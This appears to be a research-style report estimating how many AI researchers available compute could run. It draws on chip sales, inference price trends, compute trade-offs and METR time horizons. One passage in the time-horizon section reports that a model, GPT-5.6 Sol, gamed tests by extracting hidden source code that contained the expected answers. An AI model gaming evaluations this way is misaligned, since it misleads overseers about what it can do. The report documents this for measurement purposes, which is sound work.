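Nvidia publishes its revenue but not regular sales figures for each chip, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates unit sales from revenue. It divides Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products among chip models, using the company's comments to investors, and then divides each model's share by an estimated price. For a GB200 chip, that price is between $33,000 and $42,000. For TPUs, it starts from Broadcom's revenue and estimates the price from production costs and profit margins. For Huawei's chips, it relies on outside analysts.

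In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwell chips, excluding China. These figures provide a check on Epoch AI's model, which estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The model's 15% underestimate for Blackwell is small compared with the other uncertainties in counting researchers.

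The estimates for other companies are weaker. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its figures a 90% interval from about a third below the central estimate to half above it, but at least one correction was larger than that. In January 2026, Epoch AI noted in the database that it was "relatively confident" Amazon had shipped more than 2 million Trainium2 chips. In March, after incorporating Amazon's own figures, it cut its estimate from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, according to its *Changelog*. In January it had also raised its estimate of the computing power of TPUs by 36%, though the estimated number of chips rose only 5%, because it now believed Google had moved to newer models sooner.

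If estimates of prices or of tokens per day of work are off by the same factor every year, the growth rate doesn't change. A mistake about when customers switched to a new hardware generation does change the growth rate, because it assigns computing power to the wrong year. The 2.5-fold trend is safer to use than the single-year 4.6-fold figure because it covers more than two years and several manufacturers.

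Sales figures also overstate the number of chips in use. Epoch AI tries to count chips when suppliers deliver them, but data centres may take months to install them. If installation takes three months and the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, about 80% of delivered chips are in operation. Epoch AI also leaves out smaller manufacturers and does not subtract retired chips, though retirements matter little while most of the stock is under two years old.

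Nobody outside the companies knows how busy the chips are. The 65% figure comes from benchmarks of systems under load, but real demand varies during the day. Anthropic has cut usage quotas at peak hours and rewarded customers for off-peak use, so it probably has spare capacity for part of the day. Research agents could use that capacity, since they do not need to respond immediately.

The size of the leading closed models is also unknown, and it could change the token counts severalfold. In May 2026 OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per token for GPT-5.5 as Moonshot charged for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that about half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Moonshot sells nearly at cost. If so, GPT-5.5 would cost almost four times as much to run per token as Kimi K2.6, and the same chips would produce about a quarter as many tokens.

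The best models have since moved further ahead of Kimi K2.6. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines many tests, Kimi K2.6 scored 152, eight points below GPT-5.5. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. If developers made these gains partly by building larger models, the world's chips can run fewer copies of them than the Kimi figures suggest, though each copy may achieve more.

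## Price records: how fast a fixed level of ability gets cheaper

Companies with closed models rarely reveal how much compute a task takes, but they publish prices. Forecasters therefore use the price customers pay for a fixed level of ability to estimate inference efficiency, the useful work done per unit of compute. These prices have fallen very quickly, but much of the fall has causes other than efficiency.

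### Tracking the price of a fixed score

A forecaster chooses a test and a score to match, usually the score of a well-known model. For each later date, the forecaster finds the cheapest model that scored at least as well, then fits a trend to the prices. Epoch AI did this with six benchmarks and found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score.

GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, shows how the method works. GPT-4 answered 33% of them correctly in March 2023. These were the cheapest ways to match it:

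| Released | Model | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

The price fell 312-fold in 1.75 years. The yearly rate is

$$\left(\frac{37.50}{0.12}\right)^{1/1.75} \approx 27$$

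Epoch AI reports a 40-fold fall per year because it uses a fitted line, which runs from $53 to $0.08. Neither rate describes the whole period well, because nearly all of the fall came in the first 14 months. The price then barely moved until December, although the cheapest model's score rose from 39% to 53%.

The 900-fold figure appears to come from matching GPT-4o on the same test. That record covers only four models released within seven months, and the price fell about 60-fold in that time. To fall 900-fold in a year, the price would have had to keep falling at the same pace for another five months. At the other extreme, the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval, a programming test, fell about 9-fold a year over 18 months. Epoch AI doubts that the fastest declines will last, because they are also the most recent.

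Even for a single model, the price of matching its performance depends on the test. At the end of 2024, matching GPT-4 cost $0.12 per million tokens on GPQA Diamond but $2.19 on MMLU, 18 times as much.

### Separating efficiency from hardware and profit

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running a whole benchmark instead of the price of a token. They multiplied the tokens each model used by their price at the time, then fitted this equation to data from April 2024 to November 2025:

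$$\ln P = a + b\,\ln\frac{S}{1-S} + c\,t$$

$P$ is the cost of running the benchmark, $S$ is the fraction of correct answers and $t$ is the date in years. The coefficient $c$ gives the yearly change in cost at a fixed score. The fit includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score, because a buyer who cared only about cost and score would ignore the rest.

The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software repairs, it fell 4.7-fold, but that estimate is based on only 13 observations and its 90% interval includes a rise in cost.

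To find out how much of the fall came from efficiency, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the calculation for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition between hosts should keep the prices of these models close to the cost of running them. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of using open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year, so they attribute the remaining factor of about 1.15 to shrinking profit margins on closed models. They then divided 4.6 by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware, which left a 3.2-fold yearly fall from efficiency.

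| Source of the yearly fall | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking margins | 1.15-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43-fold | 1.43-fold |
| Better software and smaller models | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Total | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

Tadepalli expresses the 3.2-fold figure as its natural logarithm, 1.17 log points a year. On GPQA Diamond, margins account for 0.14 log points a year, hardware for 0.36, and software and model size for 1.17, for a total of 1.67.

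The calculation cannot separate better software from smaller models, but comparisons of individual models suggest that model size matters a great deal. In July 2024 the cheapest open-weight model to match GPT-4 Turbo on GPQA Diamond was Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, at $3.50 per million tokens. Five months later Phi 4 did slightly better with 14 billion parameters, at $0.12. Both the price and the number of parameters fell about 29-fold. The investment firm a16z attributes part of such gains to training on far more text than developers once considered optimal. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

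The 3.2-fold estimate has a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. The hardware correction may be slightly too large. It comes from an Epoch AI estimate that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, a factor of 1.3, but Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a 30% fall in cost, a factor of 1.43. Using 1.3 would raise the estimate to 3.5.

The choice of models matters more. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models, the cost on GPQA Diamond fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than expected from cheaper hardware alone. They suggest that many developers were aiming for other things, such as speed. A laboratory would probably choose one of the best-value models to run as a researcher, but the estimate for those models comes from only 35 observations.

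Gundlach and colleagues also cite energy measurements by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who found a 3.1-fold gain between 2023 and 2025 after excluding the contribution of hardware. If that gain covers the whole two years, as the wording suggests, it is only about 1.8-fold a year and gives the 3.2-fold estimate little support.

### Why the estimate is so far below the headline figures

Gundlach and colleagues measured a total price fall of 5.3-fold, or 3.2-fold after removing hardware and margins. That adjustment explains only about a fifth of the difference, in log points, between their 3.2-fold estimate and Epoch AI's 40-fold fall on GPQA Diamond. They give three reasons for the rest: they counted the extra tokens that newer models use, left out the steep price cuts of 2023 and early 2024, and had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

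How fast the cost falls also depends on the score. It fell 31-fold a year among models with the highest GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold among those with the lowest. Research needs high ability, so efficiency in research might improve faster than 3.2-fold a year, at least for the first year or two after a model reaches a new level of ability.

The 3.2-fold figure is still better for counting AI researchers than the tenfold gain MacAskill and Moorhouse inferred from prices, because it does not count cheaper hardware twice. Multiplying it by 2.5-fold growth in compute gives 8-fold annual growth in AI research effort, with a range from about 4 to 17. The 8-fold result happens to match that of the less favourable rule in their notes.

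Combining it with the 4.6-fold growth in the capacity to run agents would still count some hardware gains twice, because Gundlach and colleagues adjusted only for cheaper arithmetic, not for faster memory or better links between chips.

### Why cheaper tokens need not make research cheaper

Researchers generally want answers that last year's models could not give. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as the price of any fixed score fell. In their example, prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, so reaching it costs ten times as much as the old score did before prices fell.

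When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running each test constant, scores among the best-value models improved about half as fast on GPQA Diamond, but only about 15% more slowly on AIME. They suggest that mathematics and programming gained more from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers and does not directly raise running costs.

Newer models can also use fewer tokens for the same result. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI data, reports that o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on university-level mathematics in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2, set to think briefly, matched that score with 5 million. Price per token does not reflect this saving. But a user who set GPT-5.2 to think for longer, to solve harder problems, might have used at least as many tokens as o4-mini did.

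Prices within a class of models fall more slowly than prices at a fixed score. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models, which are declines of 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. A laboratory that always uses the newest model in its class pays prices that fall at roughly these rates, but it also gets a better model each time.

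The average price companies paid per token fell faster in the latest year. Backlist's *Enterprise token prices fell from about $10 to $2.50 per million* (2026) quotes a May 2026 post based on spending data from the finance company Ramp. This average may overstate the fall in list prices. Text that agents reread costs around a tenth of the normal price, so a shift toward agents lowers the average even if list prices stay the same.

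List prices both rose and fell in 2026. In November the Chinese developer Qwen raised the price of one model by a third for input and two-thirds for output, and cut the prices of two others, according to the news site overfeed.news (2026). None of the three was a leading model. Developers of closed models seldom change a model's price after launch (Gundlach and colleagues found one case), so the cost of leading-edge work depends mostly on the price of each new release.

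Total bills can rise while tokens get cheaper. If the average price falls fourfold, a company still spends more if its staff use more than four times as many tokens. The programmer Simon Willison described reports in 2026 of companies surprised by how much their staff were spending on AI.

Old benchmarks are also an unreliable measure of research ability. Epoch AI notes that o3 scored 93% on MMLU and o4-mini scored 99% on HumanEval, so neither test can now distinguish between the best models. Developers may train small models on material that resembles well-known tests. Such a model could match GPT-4's score for a fraction of the price and still do worse on an unfamiliar problem. The price of completing a whole research task would be better evidence than the price of reaching a given test score.

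### Faster progress in training

The price data from Epoch AI and from Gundlach and colleagues end before 2026, when OpenAI's training results began to improve much faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$ over many tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token.

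According to overfeed.news, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%, and the model with a loss of 0.76 gave it 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss figures for OpenAI's models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

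Better software is one possible cause, but loss also falls when a developer uses more training compute. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then caught up by applying two years of accumulated research and unused compute at once. The record fits this explanation well, because loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. If gw is right, the fast pace should end once OpenAI has caught up.

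Measurement problems could also distort the curve. The text was a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures do not correct for a change in how models divide text into tokens. The use of code seems less worrying, because Ivanov tested 19 open-weight reasoning models and got much the same results with code, web pages and other text (*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, 2026).

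Ivanov's main result is that loss captures only part of progress. Among models with the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's index of general ability rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models. Reinforcement learning probably accounts for much of the difference. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning.

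Loss departed from its trend, but two broader indices of ability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens.

Even a real jump in training efficiency would be only indirect evidence about running costs. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed to train a given model by two thirds. The developer could train the same model with less compute, which would leave its running cost unchanged. The developer could also train a smaller model of the same ability, which would lower the running cost, or use the saved compute to train a larger and better model, which would raise the cost of each token. OpenAI's loss figures do not show which option it chose.

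A model's running costs can also change while its loss stays the same. Speculative decoding makes a finished model cheaper to run, and longer reasoning makes each answer more expensive. Tadepalli therefore gives inference prices half the weight in an estimate of efficiency progress and divides the other half among three less direct measures. In the data available to Tadepalli, training and inference efficiency each improved around threefold a year. To find out whether inference efficiency has improved faster since February 2026, forecasters would need to track the cost of matching an early-2026 model on tasks that are still difficult.

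## Experiments on trading training compute for inference compute

A developer can often get the same result by using more compute to train a larger model for longer, or by using more compute to run a smaller model that thinks longer or makes many attempts at each task. The rate at which inference compute can replace training compute determines how much inference an AI researcher needs, and how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of a weaker one.

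### Early measurements

The cleanest measurement of this tradeoff comes from Andy Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Each network suggested moves, and a search program then explored how the game might continue. More training or a larger search could make play stronger. On a 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the compute needed during play to reach the same strength by a factor of about 15, until the search had shrunk to a single position.

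Jones had expected play to need much less compute than training, and was surprised that compute used in one could so easily replace compute used in the other. Jones suggests this is because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated how far several techniques can shift compute between training and inference. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates in orders of magnitude, which convert to these multiples:

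| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Largest change in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 16-fold | 5-fold |
| Searching ahead, as in Hex | 40-fold | 40-fold |
| Removing less useful parameters | About 10-fold | About 10-fold |
| Many attempts, cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
| Many attempts, expensive to check | 10-fold | 28-fold |

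Their rule of thumb is that each technique can cut either training or inference compute about tenfold if the other increases by somewhat more than tenfold. They had no estimate for chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, and which today's reasoning models depend on.

### When more attempts help

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) notes that making many attempts at a problem is useful only if someone can recognise a correct one. Checking a formal proof takes little compute, but checking a research idea may require an experiment.

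Even with free checking, more attempts cannot solve every problem. If a model has a chance $p$ of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

At $p = 10\%$, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 65% of the time. But suppose the 10% is an average over a test, and the model has a 20% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. Ten attempts then solve only 45% of the problems, and more attempts can never solve more than half.

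Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, used this formula to work out which model to train when users will make many attempts. Halving a model's size allows twice as many attempts with the same compute. After fitting their equations to 106 models, they recommended training much smaller models on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Models they trained this way outperformed conventional ones given the same inference compute. However, all the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. They also counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, so the advice applies best where checking answers takes almost no effort.

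Extra inference compute can also save too little training compute to be worthwhile. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) tested models that pass each token through some of their layers more than once. A small ordinary model needed 18% more training text to match the looped version, but looping increased training compute by 16% to 25%, depending on how one counts. Looping therefore saved about as much training compute as it added, leaving little or no saving to offset the extra compute needed for every token the model would later process.

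### Reasoning models

The newest evidence does not give a single exchange rate between training and inference compute. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against treating longer reasoning, repeated attempts and search as interchangeable uses of inference compute, because they fail in different ways.

Reinforcement learning seems to reduce the need for inference compute much less than the older rule of thumb suggests. Ord's *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* compares OpenAI's published charts for its early reasoning models. On AIME, 100 times as much inference raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching a 100-fold increase in inference takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would then reduce the inference needed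 by a factor of only about 3, compared with a factor of 15 for training in Hex.

The estimate of 10,000 is weak. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis and that the charts contain few points. In a separate study at much smaller scale, one reinforcement learning method gained more than twice as much as another from the same increase in compute. Reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks they previously could not do with any amount of inference, and an exchange rate cannot measure that gain.

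Newer models can also make use of more thinking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that on hacking tasks, many older models soon stopped improving because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. Since November 2025, leading models have made productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

Some of that extra use reflects longer tasks. Across 289 software and hacking tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose with the time a person would take to do it. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that, up to some task length, an agent's cost can grow in proportion to the size of the task, staying a constant fraction of the human cost. Beyond that length, which is greater for better models, each further improvement takes more and more inference.

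People estimating the number of AI researchers usually assume that the proportional range applies. If a hard problem took 100 times as many tokens per day of human work as a routine one, chips that could run a million AI researchers on routine work could run only 10,000 on the hard problem.

### How much to spend on training and inference

Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI, argued that developers should use similar amounts of compute for training and inference. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times as much training compute cuts the inference compute needed by a factor of ten, the developer can get the same results with 10 units of each, for a total of 20 instead of 101.

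More generally, suppose that $\beta$ orders of magnitude more training saves $\alpha$ orders of magnitude of inference. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one for ideas getting harder to find.) Raising training compute $T$ by 1% costs $0.01\,T$ and saves about $0.01\,(\alpha/\beta)\,I$ of inference compute $I$. The total is lowest when the cost and the saving are equal, so

$$\frac{T}{I} = \frac{\alpha}{\beta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{training share} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

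Training gets 54% of total compute under the exchange rate from Hex and a third under Ord's rate for reinforcement learning. So even with very different exchange rates, training and inference compute stay within about a factor of two of each other.

The argument assumes that the developer can predict demand, that a unit of compute costs the same for training and inference, and that more of one can still substitute for less of the other. It also ignores the compute used for experiments, which takes a large part of AI companies' budgets. It covers all the inference a model ever does, including for customers, so it cannot show how much goes to research.

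When a training run ends, its chips can run the new model. Suppose a company trains a model on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 200 billion tokens a day. The number of AI researchers follows in three steps:

1. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as processing one at inference, so the same chips could process 600 billion tokens a day at the same utilisation.
2. Chips get less done at inference. Epoch AI assumes they reach 15% to 35% of their rated speed in pretraining and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference. The midpoints, 25% and 12.5%, halve the output to 300 billion tokens a day.
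3. At the 800,000 to 8 million tokens that GPT-5 used for a day of METR's tasks, the chips could do the work of 37,500 to 375,000 people.

The model's size does not affect the result, because it affects the compute needed for training and inference equally. If the company already used as many chips for inference as for training, the freed chips would double its AI workforce. The increase would last only until the company needed the chips for its next training run.

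More chips can also add researchers indirectly, by making the next model better. Epoch AI models output as proportional to $I \times T^c$, where $I$ is inference compute, $T$ is training compute and $c$ is around 1. Tenfold more training compute then reduces the inference compute needed for the same output by a factor of $10^c$. With $c = 1$, doubling both kinds of compute quadruples output. If both grew 2.5-fold a year, research effort would grow 6.25-fold a year even without better software, or about fourfold with Ord's exchange rate ($c = 0.5$). This growth can continue only while the trade-off holds, and Epoch AI expects it to hold over a few orders of magnitude.

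### Pricing quality against quantity

Cunningham and colleagues express the trade-off between better models and more copies in one formula:

$$N = K \times C^{\gamma}$$

$N$ is effective AI labour, $K$ is the inference compute used for research, and $C$ is the model's capability, defined as $e^{\text{ECI}}$. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's index of general ability. The exponent $\gamma$ determines how strongly capability affects effective labour. One more ECI point multiplies effective labour by $e^{\gamma}$, so with $\gamma$ between 0.15 and 0.3, it has the same effect as 16% to 35% more inference compute.

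This range comes from Villalobos and Atkinson's trade-offs. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ECI rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. A $\gamma$ of 0.15 therefore means that ten times as much training compute reduces the inference compute needed by a factor of about 9, and a $\gamma$ of 0.3 means a factor of about 90.

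The uncertainty grows with the gap in ability. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. By the formula, a unit of inference compute running Opus 4.8 does as much research as 11 units running the older model if $\gamma$ is 0.15, and as much as 122 if it is 0.3. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this range for $\gamma$ is out of date and combines two studies of different tasks and model generations.

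Under their spending-share rule, if inference takes 5% of the research budget, one more ECI point raises total research effort by only about 0.75% to 1.5%.

### Human experts and AI models on the same research tasks

*TasteVal*, published in October 2026, measures research quality more directly. Its designers, Jaffe and Sherburn, wrote eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or improving a model with further training. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI agent, the same in every run, writes the code. Each run gets 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip, not counting the model's own thinking.

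Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and the same limits. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. A model's compute multiplier, which is its score, is the experimental compute the expert needs to reach a result divided by the compute the model needs to reach the same result. A model that matches the expert's result in 20 hours instead of 40 has a multiplier of 2.

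| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 |
| Opus 5.0, maximum thinking | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 |
| Best human expert on each task | 1.00 | |
| Opus 5.0, medium thinking | 0.97 | 0.58 to 1.81 |
| Opus 5.0, low thinking | 0.58 | 0.39 to 0.93 |

An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models because it sets their average run against the best human attempt. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

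Opus 5.5's lead is mostly in speed. Its final scores were only 14% better than the experts', measured from a weak starting solution. The tasks suit AI because they have clear scores and quick feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The test also leaves out choosing which problems to work on.

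To test the effect of more thinking, they made Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It searched the literature more widely, predicted results and listed reasons to stop an experiment early. This setup produced the uncertain 38% gain in efficiency over maximum thinking, measured on six of the tasks, at a 53% higher total cost. Even if the gain is real, it is worth the price mainly when experimental chips are scarce. The setup also cost 42% more than Opus 5.5, which did about as well, so switching to the better model was the cheaper way to improve.

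A model can replace an experiment with more thinking only if it can predict the result. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best model's accuracy was about halfway between that of simply guessing the previous score and the maximum that random variation allows. More thinking may therefore replace some experiments.

### Why many weak researchers may not equal one strong one

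Like the standard equation that Tadepalli criticises, the formula with $\gamma$ implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This substitution works when a weak model has some chance of success and a checker can identify the successes, but not when the project includes a step that the weak model cannot do at all.

*TasteVal* suggests that weaker models also run out of useful things to try. The older model o1 mostly adjusted the settings of its first solution, and the experts matched o1's final score with about 7% of the compute it used. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs still improved their result after 30 hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. Many copies of a weak model might therefore repeat the same limited set of experiments.

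Someone also has to judge which copy's result to trust. The strongest human experts measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored gains smaller than that variation, but Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. A laboratory that ran thousands of such agents and kept the highest score would often choose a result that scored well by chance.

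## Benchmark comparisons: the tokens and dollars that match an hour of research work

To convert inference compute into a number of researchers, forecasters need to know how much compute it takes to do an hour of human work. The best evidence comes from tasks that both people and AI agents have attempted. On short software and research tasks with clear goals, agents cost a few percent as much as people. That advantage shrinks, and can reverse, when easy improvements run out or when someone has to check the result carefully.

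### How METR measures time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to finish each task as quickly as they can, and times them. These professionals have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' completion times. METR uses estimates where it has no reliable times.

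METR then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to its chance of success:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/H)^{b}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $H$ is the model's time horizon, and $b$ determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When $t = H$, the model's chance of success is one half. If $b$ were 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

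The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks near its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running GPT-5 again would therefore help only on the tasks with mixed results.

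| Model | Date of METR's estimate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 hours, if cheating counts as failure |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The last figure comes from METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks because METR considered time horizons above 16 hours unreliable on the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that horizons now double every 3.6 months, which would be tenfold growth a year.

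Individual horizons are very uncertain. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that METR often has to guess how long its longest tasks take humans. Estimates also depend on how METR scores cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) put its horizon at 11.3 hours counting these attempts as failures, 71 hours excluding them, and more than 270 hours counting them as successes. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

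The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their absolute lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with different treatments of the human times, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could still bias the doubling time.

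The same proportional increase in human task time also does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

### What an hour of work costs as tasks get longer

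Forecasters can use a model's horizon to judge which tasks it can do, but the number of researchers a chip can replace depends on what each task costs. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord tried to estimate this cost from a chart that METR had published with its GPT-5 results. The chart plotted each model's horizon against its spending limit per task. Ord divided the spending by the horizon to get a cost per hour of human work.

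Each model had a most efficient level of spending, beyond which extra spending lengthened its horizon less and less. At that level, work that takes a human an hour cost between $0.40 (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 (o3), compared with about $120 for a human engineer. The cost was far higher near the limit of a model's ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours.

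Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord saw this as moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best AI work is rising exponentially. If so, models might be too expensive to use when they first reach a given horizon, and practical automation would lag further and further behind METR's trend.

A 2026 reply to Ord used METR's records of individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. For each model's successful runs on tasks close to its horizon, the reply divided the cost of the tokens by the cost of a person doing the same task. The ratio was about 3% for current leading models, and it had not risen as models improved.

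The author also calculated how horizons would have grown if users had spent no more than a set fraction of the human cost. If an engineer costs $120 an hour, a cap of 1/32 allows $3.75 for a one-hour task and $30 for an eight-hour task. The author multiplied the chance that a model solves a task by the chance that a solution costs less than the cap, then found the longest task for which the product is at least 50%. Even with the 1/32 cap, this affordable horizon doubled about every three months, about as fast as the uncapped horizon.

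Most of the disagreement comes from how the two define cost. GPT-5's successful runs on one- to two-hour tasks cost a median of $1.29. Under Ord's method, GPT-5 needs a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range, because expensive successes on much longer tasks also raise the fitted horizon. Ord's method in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. According to the reply, this overstates the cost of a typical success by 9 to 64 times, depending on the model.

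The data differ too. METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the prices of o1, an older and more expensive model. Ord suspected that this made the estimates several times too high. Much of the upward trend depends on those two models.

The reply is biased in the other direction because it counts only successes, and models probably succeed more often on cheaper tasks. When its author included failed runs, the ratio rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but hardly changed for most other models. The reply's definition is better for counting researchers, since it measures what finished work costs. Ord's figures are closer to what a laboratory must be prepared to spend if it gives every task the same budget and cannot predict which ones will be expensive.

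The reply's data can also be converted into tokens. OpenAI's list price for GPT-5 was $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. The reply's author priced all tokens at the average of the two, so $1.29 buys about 230,000 tokens, or between 115,000 and 230,000 per hour of human work. If half of all attempts fail and failures use as many tokens as successes, each hour of successful work takes 230,000 to 460,000 tokens. Both ranges fall within Epoch AI's estimate of 100,000 to 1 million.

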